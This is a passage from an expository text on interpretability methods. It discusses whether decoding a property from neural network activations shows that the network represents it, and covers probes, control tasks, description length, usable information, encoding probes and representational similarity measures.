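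In 2016 several groups brought the method to artificial networks. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, a linear probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99 per cent of the time. The error was 94 per cent after the first block of layers and 31 per cent after the last, with only one slight rise in between. This regularity surprised them, because training directly pushes a network to make the categories linearly separable only at its last layer.

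They also probed a small, untrained network designed to read handwritten digits. The probe's error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across the network's random layers. Random processing can therefore make a property easier to decode, so a high probe score on a trained network is not by itself evidence that the network learned anything about the property during training.

### The informational account

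If an internal state gets its content from what it depends on, it seems to represent any property that can be decoded from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts causal theories of this kind with "picture theories", which appeal to similarity between a representation and what it represents.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines information by the same certainty he requires of an indicator, and adds that the receiver must not already have been certain. A fuel gauge can carry information whether or not anyone looks at it or knows how to read it. On this view, a probe that always distinguishes weekends from weekdays has found information that was already in the vectors.

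Most probes fall short of this standard because they make errors. Dretske insisted on certainty because a lower threshold creates problems when information is combined or copied. Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough, and a vector made it 91 per cent likely that the day was a Saturday and 91 per cent likely that the sentence was a question. If the two were independent, the chance that both were true would be only 83 per cent, so the vector would carry each piece of information without carrying both together. Similarly, if each copy is 91 per cent reliable, a copy of a copy may fall below the threshold although no single step lost the information.

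The dependence must also be lawful, and a test set may not show whether it is. If every sphere in a collection happens to be plastic, a state could depend on an object's shape but not its material. A researcher who labelled the objects "plastic" and "not plastic" might still decode the labels perfectly from that state. She would have to test a wooden sphere or a plastic cube to discover the mistake.

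Dretske held that even perfect information is not enough for belief. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle, but a person can believe one of these things without believing the others. Beliefs are also often false, which information can't be. Dretske therefore added two requirements. The system must extract one piece of information and discard the rest, just as the statement "that is an apple" leaves out the colour and position that a photograph would show. The internal structure must also have acquired the function of carrying that information during learning. If a child who has learned to recognise birds sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the child's belief is false because the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to respond to birds.

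Whether a structure has that job depends on the learner's own responses. Every sample of water a child sees contains oxygen atoms, so an outside decoder could report oxygen as easily as water. Dretske would test the child with rust, which contains oxygen but doesn't look or behave like water. A child who doesn't call it water has not learned to respond to oxygen. There is no equivalent test for a probe, because its answers come from the probe's training rather than the network's.

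### Why the pixels would represent every object

Information theory shows how little it takes for a layer to carry information. Let C be a concept label, such as whether a photograph contains a lion, X the pixels, and H a layer's activations. The mutual information I(C; X) measures how much, on average, the pixels reduce uncertainty about the label. Because the network computes H from X alone, the data-processing inequality applies:

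I(C; H) ≤ I(C; X).

*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof. The information that X and H together carry about C is the same whichever of them we count first, so

I(C; X) + I(C; H | X) = I(C; H) + I(C; X | H).

The vertical bar means "once we know". Once we know the pixels, the activations add no information, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right is never negative, so the inequality follows. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) proves a version for error rates, showing that the best possible classifier for the input errs no more often than the best possible classifier for anything computed from it.

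If carrying information were enough for representation, the input pixels would represent lions at least as well as any layer of the network. Neuroscientists call the corresponding problem in vision "decoding from the retina". Alain and Bengio illustrate the point by printing a photograph of a lion beside the same file in hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to react.

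The same inequality holds between two layers if everything that reaches the later one passes through the earlier one. It can fail for parts of a network. In a language model, attention brings in information from other words, so the vector for one word may carry more about the sentence in a later layer than in an earlier one. The inequality can also fail when connections skip layers. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned its task, but their probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

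A rising probe score therefore usually reflects a change of format. Suppose one layer holds code B, the circle in scrambled order, and the next converts it to code C, with one coordinate per day. Both layers carry about 0.86 bits about whether it is the weekend, the maximum if the seven days are equally common. The best linear probe gets one day in seven wrong on code B but makes no mistakes on code C.

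*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) constructs a case in which a logistic probe, a linear probe that outputs the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, predicts whether a classifier's answer is correct. The probe's prediction improves by about 0.026 nats (a unit of information) when it receives an extra variable, although that variable is computed entirely from the outputs the probe already had.

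Some researchers respond by changing the measure of information. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), the vectors of BERT, an early language model, provably contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence, yet are much more useful in practice. The paper proposes measuring information from the point of view of an agent learning from data. By this measure, processing can add information by making a pattern easier for the agent to learn.

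### Linear readout as a stand-in for the next stage

The more common fix keeps the ordinary notion of information and restricts the decoder. If a linear probe can recover a property, a single further stage of processing could too. In the brain, that stage might be one neuron that computes a weighted sum of the signals in the pattern. Many neuroscientists call a property "explicitly" represented when such a sum can extract it. By this standard, the retina and raw pixels do not explicitly represent most objects. The standard fits the last layer of an image classifier well, since a linear classifier reads that layer.

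Elsewhere, a linear probe is a less accurate stand-in for the next stage of processing. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most steps between layers of a language network are non-linear, as are many computations within single neurons, so a linear probe may miss information that the next stage can extract. Baker and colleagues add that a probe may also recover information that a neuron cannot, because a neuron receives input from only a small fraction of the others and so cannot form a weighted sum over all of them. They also note that a person's brain does contain a decoder that can recover objects from that person's retinal signals. One could say that the retina represents objects for that person, much as an encrypted file represents its contents for someone with the key.

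A more basic problem is that a property can be linearly decodable even though the next layer, itself linear, receives no information about it. Training fits the probe's weights to the property, whereas the next layer's weights are already fixed and may cancel out the direction that the probe uses.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that linear readout has a firmer basis in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Once an attention head has computed how much weight to give each word, it copies information between words by matrix multiplication. The final step, which turns a vector into scores for possible next words, is also a matrix multiplication. Suppose one of these linear steps reads a feature from a vector h by computing w · h, where w is fixed. If two contexts must give the same reading, then w · h₁ = w · h₂, so w · (h₁ − h₂)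 = 0, and the two vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The reading therefore depends on the same direction in every context.

The algebra is sound, but it assumes that a linear step can read the feature, which Saurez and colleagues build into their definition of a "communicable" feature. Their theorem describes what such features must look like but doesn't show that any particular feature, such as the weekend, is one of them. They also acknowledge that the theorem may not cover features that act through non-linear parts of the network, including the part of attention that determines which words to copy from.

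Their experiment tests what happens when the final reader is not linear. They trained a two-layer transformer on division in an arithmetic where numbers wrap round at 97, and replaced its linear output step with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems. A linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 per cent, though guessing would give about 1 per cent. In some runs the network still arranged the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded. The result supports the idea that readers influence format. It also shows that a linear probe can miss information that a network is using.

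Saurez and colleagues then built a probe without training it. They took the vector for a country's name, such as "France", subtracted the average for five countries, and used the result as the probe's weights. In Llama-3-8B, these weights correctly classified 83 per cent of phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower", compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In GPT-2 Small, they classified 38 per cent correctly. Each number comes from the attention head that did best, so it probably overstates how well the method works in the model as a whole. The Llama result still suggests that the name and the description share a direction, which would be hard to explain if the trained probe's success came only from its training.

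### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues gave a name to the inference from readable to represented. According to the "decoder's dictum", if a researcher can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows:

1. Decoding reveals information that is latent in neural activity.
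2. If neural activity represents something by means of a code, it must be possible to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format suited to its use as a carrier of that information.
4. Linear classifiers are similar enough to the brain's own decoding procedures to stand in for them.
5. Successful linear decoding is therefore good evidence of what the activity represents.

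The second premise is that represented information can be decoded, so it cannot alone support the reverse inference, that decodable information is represented. The argument depends mainly on the claim that linear classifiers resemble the brain's own decoders. Researchers already reject the dictum for powerful non-linear classifiers, because these can extract almost anything from a brain region, including information that the brain could not use. Linear classifiers seem safer because a neuron could perform the same computation.

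Ritchie and colleagues reply that a method can be biologically plausible and still be "informationally greedy". A linear classifier will use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain relies on it. Their leading example is orientation in V1, where neuroscientists know a good deal about the code. Neurons that prefer similar orientations sit together in columns, on a scale of about two millimetres in humans. Voxels are usually larger than that, so it is puzzling that a classifier can decode orientation from them. The classifier may be picking up small imbalances in how voxels sample the columns, a larger-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the striped image. So although V1 does represent orientation, the classifier's success may have little to do with how V1 represents it.

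Motion gives a more striking mismatch. Seymour and colleagues (2009), whose results Ritchie and colleagues cite, classified motion correctly 86 per cent of the time from V1 and 65 per cent from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to it. A later study found that V1, but not MT+, had a bias in its response to different directions, which would explain its better score. Comparing decoding scores can therefore rank two areas in the wrong order, though V1 may still genuinely represent motion, since many of its cells respond to it.

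Failures to decode can also mislead. Dubois and colleagues (2015) scanned areas of the macaque brain that respond to faces. They could decode the direction a face was turned from the scans, but in the front areas they could not decode whose face it was. Yet recordings from single neurons showed that those areas strongly represented identity.

Part of this evidence depends on the limits of brain scanners. A voxel blurs the activity of many neurons, whereas a researcher can record every activation in an artificial network exactly. Probes of these networks are therefore less likely to miss information in the way Dubois and colleagues found, although a linear probe can still fail on a non-linear code, as in the arithmetic experiment. The risk that a probe exploits incidental differences is at least as much of a concern, because thousands of activations contain many more such differences than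 a few hundred voxels.

### Three defences of the dictum

Ritchie and colleagues cite studies and reviews by leading figures in the field to answer the possible objection that nobody really believes the dictum. One of these, a paper by Kriegeskorte and Bandettini, defines decoding as reading out representational content. Ritchie and colleagues accept that many studies use decoding more carefully. For example, researchers who decode a remembered pattern from V1 may conclude only that V1 helps with the memory task.

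Another defence restricts the dictum to the regions where decoding works best. The motion results count against this, because decoding worked best outside the region specialised for motion. The restriction would also encourage researchers to treat weak decoding as evidence that a region lacks a representation, and the face results show that this inference can be mistaken.

The most promising defence requires that decoding predict behaviour. Williams and colleagues (2007) asked people to distinguish shapes, and could decode the shape category from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. In the later area, decoding succeeded only when people answered correctly. In early visual cortex, it did not depend on whether their answers were correct. This suggests that only the later area's information guided the answers.

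Ritchie and colleagues regard decodability as useful but insufficient evidence of representation. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether someone perceives a visual illusion, although V1 mainly encodes simple features such as brightness and orientation. V1 activity affects later areas, which determine what the person reports. More generally, a region may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a format that still needs several stages of processing.

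### Bringing back the arrangement of states

To repair the argument, they propose testing whether a psychological model can predict behaviour from how the activity patterns are arranged. Psychologists have long represented stimuli as points in a space built from people's judgements of similarity, and used distances in that space to predict choices and reaction times. If the brain's activity patterns have the same arrangement, the same model should predict behaviour from them directly.

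Sha and colleagues (2015) collected similarity ratings for pictures of animals and objects and compared them with brain activity for the same pictures. Where the two matched, a single dimension from less to more animate explained the activity best, rather than a sharp division between living and non-living things. In two studies, Carlson and Ritchie measured how far each activity pattern lay from a linear classifier's boundary. People categorised an object faster when its pattern was further from the boundary, as a standard model of decision-making predicts.

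Ritchie and colleagues argue that these studies make it implausible that the information is in the brain but in the wrong format, because the format itself predicts behaviour. They do not claim that the studies settle what the brain represents. Their argument brings a kind of resemblance back into the case for decoding, but this resemblance is between brain activity and people's judgements, which may not match the world.

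The repair makes accidental success less likely, since an arbitrary difference between two conditions would rarely reproduce a whole pattern of similarities or reaction times. But the objection that Ritchie and colleagues raise against simpler ways of predicting behaviour still applies. If one region sends an exact copy of its activity to another region that has no effect on the decision, the copy will have the same distances and predict reaction times equally well. An experimenter could tell the two regions apart only by disturbing each in turn and seeing whether people's judgements changed.

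## How strong may the decoder be?

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may show only that the probe learned the task. Even a linear probe, the simplest kind in common use, can learn a lot when it reads thousands of activations.

### Fitting random labels

Suppose a researcher has N activation vectors in d dimensions and labels each one "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. A linear probe fits these labels if some weights and a constant give every "yes" a positive score and every "no" a negative one. Requiring a score of exactly 1 for each "yes" and −1 for each "no" gives N equations in d + 1 unknowns. If the vectors are in general position (in two dimensions, no three on a line), these equations have a solution whenever N is at most d + 1. So in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 such vectors, including a random one.

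In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the labellings that a linear cut can produce for any number of points in general position:

L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula comes from adding points one at a time. Any labelling that a cut can produce for the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a suitable cut can pass exactly through the new point. Forcing a cut through a point uses up one dimension, so L(N, d) = L(N−1, d) + L(N−1, d−1). For the seven days on code A's circle, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 6 + 15), which is where the figure of 44 labellings came from.

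A linear cut can produce exactly half of all labellings of N examples in d dimensions when N = 2(d + 1). In 4,096 dimensions, that is 8,194 examples. The share then falls steeply, to below one in a trillion at 9,000 examples.

Testing on held-out vectors exposes this kind of fitting. Coin tosses for the training examples carry no information about those for the test examples, so the probe's test score drops to about 50 per cent. But real labels have regularities that the training and test sets share. Most English words are each nearly always used as one part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word from its vector can memorise a tag for each word and score well on new sentences, even if the network has worked out nothing about grammar.

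### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise in this way. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 whose recurrent layers read a sentence in both directions. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, using the real tags' frequencies, and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying the word and recalling its arbitrary tag. They defined

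selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They trained each probe on about 40,000 sentences, using vectors from ELMo's first recurrent layer.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Even the linear probe memorised most of the random tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did help reliably, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

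The results were less clear when the probes had to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on. The simplest probe got 89.0 per cent right, with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3 per cent right, but it scored slightly higher than that on the control task. Its extra accuracy may reflect real grammatical information that the simpler probe could not extract, though selectivity cannot show whether it does. Hewitt and Liang allow that a researcher might prefer the more complex probe here.

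Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which states from a model's written reasoning will let it recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases at the layers studied. Their average advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

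*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a network genuinely encodes the property. That is too strong, because a highly selective probe could still be using another property that correlates with the labels, such as a word's ending. The survey's claim that low selectivity leaves the question open is more cautious.

The three codes for the days of the week show why. Suppose a control task assigns each day a random "yes" or "no". Code C gives each day its own coordinate, which is about as readable as a format can be. A linear probe on it gets the weekend and every random labelling completely right, so its selectivity is zero. On code A, the best linear probe gets the weekend right and averages 89 per cent over the random labellings, for a selectivity of 11 points. A format therefore scores well on selectivity only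 if it makes some groupings easy to read and others hard.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports such a case with a method that prompts a language model to do the probing task instead of attaching a classifier. The method reached 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that random labels cannot already be encoded in the representation, since a network that encodes which word it is reading already has most of the information the control task requires.

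### Networks with random weights

Another baseline keeps the probe and the labels but replaces the network with one that has not learned the task. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes could tag parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained recurrent network as from a trained one. Probes on the trained networks were clearly more accurate only when they had fewer training examples.

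Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe tagged words with 96.3 per cent accuracy from that network's output and 96.6 per cent from ELMo's trained second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing. But when the tags were random, the probe's accuracy was about 76 per cent for the untrained network and 65 per cent for ELMo's second layer. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe there probably used other information to tag words so well.

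By the same measure, ELMo's second layer was more selective than its first (31.4 against 26.0), although probes tagged words slightly more accurately from the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to decode from the first layer, which is closer to the input.

A random network passes on much of its input in a form from which a probe can often recover the word, so it is not a neutral baseline. Here the word vectors also came from a trained model. If the probe scores the same on the trained and random networks, then training the network was not needed for that score, but the two networks may still have very different formats. The comparison also assumes that the probe is equally good at reading both.

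### Description length

Since accuracy barely distinguishes these cases, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort needed to achieve it. They imagine that Alice has a set of activation vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice has to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is zero bits when p is 1 and one bit when p is one half. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the total also has to include the bits needed to convey it.

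In the online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | their vectors),

where each block's probabilities come from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. Voita and Titov used the first 0.1 per cent of the data, then 0.2, 0.4 and so on, roughly doubling each time. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code.

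The variational code prices the probe directly:

L = KL(β‖α) + the average cost of the labels when the probe's weights are drawn from β.

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is a narrower one that Alice chooses to fit the data. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much β differs from α, and is smaller when the weights don't need to be precise. Voita and Titov chose α to favour probes with few active units.

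They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a large two-hidden-layer probe. Sending all the tags without a model would have taken about 5,100 kilobits. The online code, using ELMo's first recurrent layer, took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, although the accuracies were much closer, at 97.5 and 91.9 per cent. The variational method also pruned unnecessary units, leaving 55 and 35 at the second and third levels of the probe for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

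The difference was more striking for ELMo's word vectors, which do not depend on the rest of the sentence. The probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent), because each word's random tag never changes. The real tags still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. The probe was more accurate on the random task in eight of its ten versions, but the real task had the shorter description length in all ten. Changing the random seed could also reverse which of ELMo's two recurrent layers had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

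Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. Across seven language tasks, the trained network nearly always gave shorter codes. The two methods gave opposite results in one case, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code was slightly shorter for the random version of the second layer (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), but the online code was shorter for the trained version (55 against 65).

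*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still uses description length to study language models. Ivanova and colleagues recommend description length as an alternative to limiting the probe in advance, because it measures how easily a property can be extracted instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

Description length still depends on what the researcher counts as simple. The variational code depends on the distribution α, and the online code depends on how quickly the chosen probe learns. Suppose Bob has to learn a linear map from each day's vector to the next day's. In code A, three examples determine the map for all seven days. In code C, he needs an example for every day, because examples from six days don't help with the seventh. Description length can therefore be shorter for a code that resembles the week, even though the measure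 comes from the decoding tradition.

### Usable information

Another approach keeps the idea of information but limits who may use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of permitted decoders. For each decoder they calculate the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. The lowest value that any decoder in V can reach or approach is H_V(Y | X), the uncertainty that remains about a property Y given the vector X. The usable information is the improvement over decoders that do not see X:

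I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The set V must include decoders that ignore their input, so the result can't be negative. If V contains every possible decoder, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions of a number, with bell-curve errors of fixed width, the formula gives the variance that a linear regression explains.

All three codes for the days of the week carry the same 0.86 bits about whether the day falls on a weekend. If V contains only linear probes that output a probability, all 0.86 bits are usable in codes A and C, but only about 0.26 bits are usable in code B, which places the days around the circle in scrambled order.

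Processing can increase usable information, unlike ordinary information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. Usable information also depends on direction, since encrypting a message may be easy even when recovering it is hard. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses this asymmetry to compare what two networks' representations make available to a given kind of decoder.

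A limited set of decoders also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks as the number of examples grows, but can be larger if the set is better at fitting random noise. The same problem underlies Cover's count, because a set of decoders that can fit any labels needs many more examples before its score is reliable.

The researcher now has to say what V is, which makes the assumption about format explicit. The choice of V can change whether information counts as present. For example, fairness researchers sometimes train a representation to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, by making a particular decoder fail to predict it. On three standard datasets, Xu and colleagues found that this generally worked against the kind of decoder used in training but not against other kinds, so a claim that the attribute was gone would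 have been true only for the first kind.

### The case for the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should not limit the probe at all. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. For any probe q,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

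where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing R, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average penalty, −log q, for the correct answer. The gap between the two sides depends on how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A better probe makes the gap smaller, so the best probe gives the best estimate. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes grammar or only that the probe learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false choice, because a probe can learn the task from a representation only if the information is there.

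Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A control task gives each word one random tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The best probe for a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that a more powerful probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They saw this as a possible sign that the probe was combining clues the network had not combined. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more powerful probe made fewer mistakes overall, so a weaker one increases the risk of misreading the network.

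"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compares a representation with a simplified version of itself instead of using control tasks. It tests multilingual BERT in eleven languages, with fastText as the simplified version because it gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Each estimate of how much information a representation carries about a linguistic property comes from the best of 50 deep probes. For parts of speech, BERT's estimates were higher than fastText's in only five languages, by at most 9 per cent of the total uncertainty. For grammatical relations, they were higher in all eleven, by at most about 12 per cent.

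In the other six languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was about the same for BERT as for fastText, or slightly lower. If the estimates were accurate, BERT's could not be lower, because a word's BERT vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes could not learn this mapping from limited data. So even the best of 50 powerful probes partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

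Pimentel and colleagues accept that, with perfect probes, a comparison between BERT and fastText would show how much a sentence helps with tagging its words, which is a fact about language and not about BERT. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on ease of extraction, although they don't offer a measure of it. They therefore disagree with Hewitt and Liang less than it first appears. Pimentel and colleagues are right to favor the best-performing probe if the aim is to estimate information, but few researchers want only that, because the input usually contains the information anyway.

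The right strength depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Someone checking whether a model's activations reveal private information should use the strongest decoder available, because an attacker might do the same. Someone claiming that the next layer can use a property needs a decoder similar to that layer. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, report an argument that probes should share the architecture of the network they read, which may mean making them non-linear. They also describe an extreme case, in which a language model is attached to a fixed image encoder and trained to write captions. One could call the language model a very powerful probe, but nobody would credit the image encoder with the ability to write.

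Strong probes can also hide a simple format. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy reached 99 per cent in a middle layer. A piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and no linear cut can combine two yes-or-no facts in this way. A more powerful probe could have learned the combination and decoded the colours well, and the researchers might then have missed the simpler format. (A similar difficulty affects the maps that researchers fit between a network's states and a proposed algorithm before intervening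 on them.)

### Predicting activations from properties

Predicting activations from properties, as Ivanova and colleagues recommend, shows how much of the activations each property accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, call a model that does this an "encoding probe". They represent each input by several sets of known properties and fit a linear regression from all of them to the network's activations. The part that the regression fails to predict is the unexplained variance:

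UV = sum of squared errors ÷ total variation in the activations = 1 − R².

They then leave out one set of properties, fit the regression again, and measure how much UV rises. These increases are all on the same scale, whereas decoding scores for different properties are hard to compare, because naming one of 250 speakers is a different task from naming one of several dozen speech sounds.

They mainly studied wav2vec2, a speech model with twelve layers of 768 units, using about 230,000 short slices of recorded speech. At the best layer for each property, a decoder identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. These figures are averaged over speakers or sounds so that common ones do not dominate. But removing the acoustic or phonetic properties from the encoding probe raised UV more than removing the speaker's identity did.

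The contrast was sharper after further training. In a version trained to recognise speakers, a decoder could still identify speech sounds from the top layers better than chance, but phonetic properties contributed almost nothing to predicting the activations in those layers. Almost all the variation in those activations depended on who was speaking. A version trained to transcribe speech showed the reverse. A decoder could identify the speaker from its top layers, but the speaker accounted for very little of the variation in their activations.

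An encoding probe can also separate properties that usually occur together. A decoder might recover a word's part of speech from the word's identity alone. In both BERT and the speech models, removing grammatical properties raised UV even when the regression still had information about each word. The models therefore encoded grammatical information beyond word identity, at least as the study's word vectors captured that identity.

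The increase in UV measures only what the other properties can't explain. If two properties are nearly interchangeable, removing either one changes little, although together they may explain a lot. Such overlap probably isn't why speaker identity contributed so little in wav2vec2, since a linear classifier given the acoustic and phonetic properties identified the speaker only 7 per cent of the time.

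The number of values used to describe a property matters more. Shen and colleagues used 100 numbers for each word but only 25 for its acoustics. When they compressed the word information to 25 numbers, its contribution fell to about 57 per cent of the original. They therefore trust comparisons of the same property across models more than rankings of different properties. In an extreme example from Ivanova and colleagues, a list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict a language model's activations better than grammatical labels would, but it would offer little insight into the model.

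If a property explains only a small share of the variance, it is not a major source of the differences among the activation vectors, at least for these inputs and in a form that the regression can capture. The network may still use the property. Suppose one unit in a layer of 768 is 1 for weekend sentences and −1 for the rest, with each equally common, while the other 767 units vary just as much for unrelated reasons. The weekend property explains 0.13 per cent of the variance, but a linear probe decodes it perfectly and the next layer could depend on it completely. If we multiply that unit's activation by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten, the next layer receives the same signal, but the property's share of the variance rises to about 12 per cent.

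The size of the share does affect the arrangement of the vectors. Before the change of scale, the average squared distance is 1,534 between two weekend sentences and 1,538 between a weekend and a weekday sentence. Anyone who compared the vectors only by their distances would have trouble telling weekend sentences from weekday ones.

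## What the geometry of activations implies about decoding

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that geometry and decoding are closely linked when the decoder is penalized for large weights. Their result covers several of the measures that researchers use to compare arrangements of activation vectors. Geometry and decoding can still look almost independent, as in the example with 768 units, where a probe decodes the weekend perfectly although the distances between vectors barely reflect it.

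### How researchers measure resemblance

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes two choices the method involves. The researcher first chooses how to compare two inputs, such as by the distance between their activation vectors, and makes a table of all the pairs for each system. She then chooses how to compare the tables. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the original proposal was a Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. One of the tables can also describe the concept itself. For the days of the week, it could list how many days apart the two days in each of the 21 pairs are. Code A, the circle in calendar order, scores 1 against that table, while Code B, the scrambled circle, scores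 −0.36 because it never places consecutive days side by side.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from dot products. Let X be a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, with each column's mean subtracted, and let Y be the same for a second system. The table XXᵀ then holds the dot product of every pair of inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, popularised the linear version:

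CKA = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) ÷ (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two tables. Each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one table's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it. Its value ranges from 0 to 1. CKA and RSA are closely related, because removing the row and column means from a table of squared distances gives −2 times XXᵀ. One difference is that CKA includes the diagonal, which compares each input with itself, while RSA uses only pairs of different inputs.

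Procrustes distance compares the two clouds of points directly. It is the smallest total distance that remains after rotating and reflecting one cloud to fit the other:

P(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖,

where Q is any rotation or reflection. If one system has fewer units, the researcher adds columns of zeros.

Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole cloud doesn't change any of the three measures. Rescaling it doesn't change RSA or CKA either, but it does change Procrustes distance unless the researcher first gives both clouds the same size. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, finds the directions in the two spaces along which the activations correlate best. Its result stays the same under every invertible linear map, including one that stretches a single axis.

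The next layer's weights can undo such stretches, which is a good reason to ignore them, but Kornblith and colleagues argued against doing so on two grounds. First, they proved that any measure ignoring such stretches gives the same score to every layer whose activations have as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. Code C has one dimension per day, so a linear map can turn it into any other code with seven independent vectors, even random ones. Second, gradient descent is sensitive to scale, and networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions.

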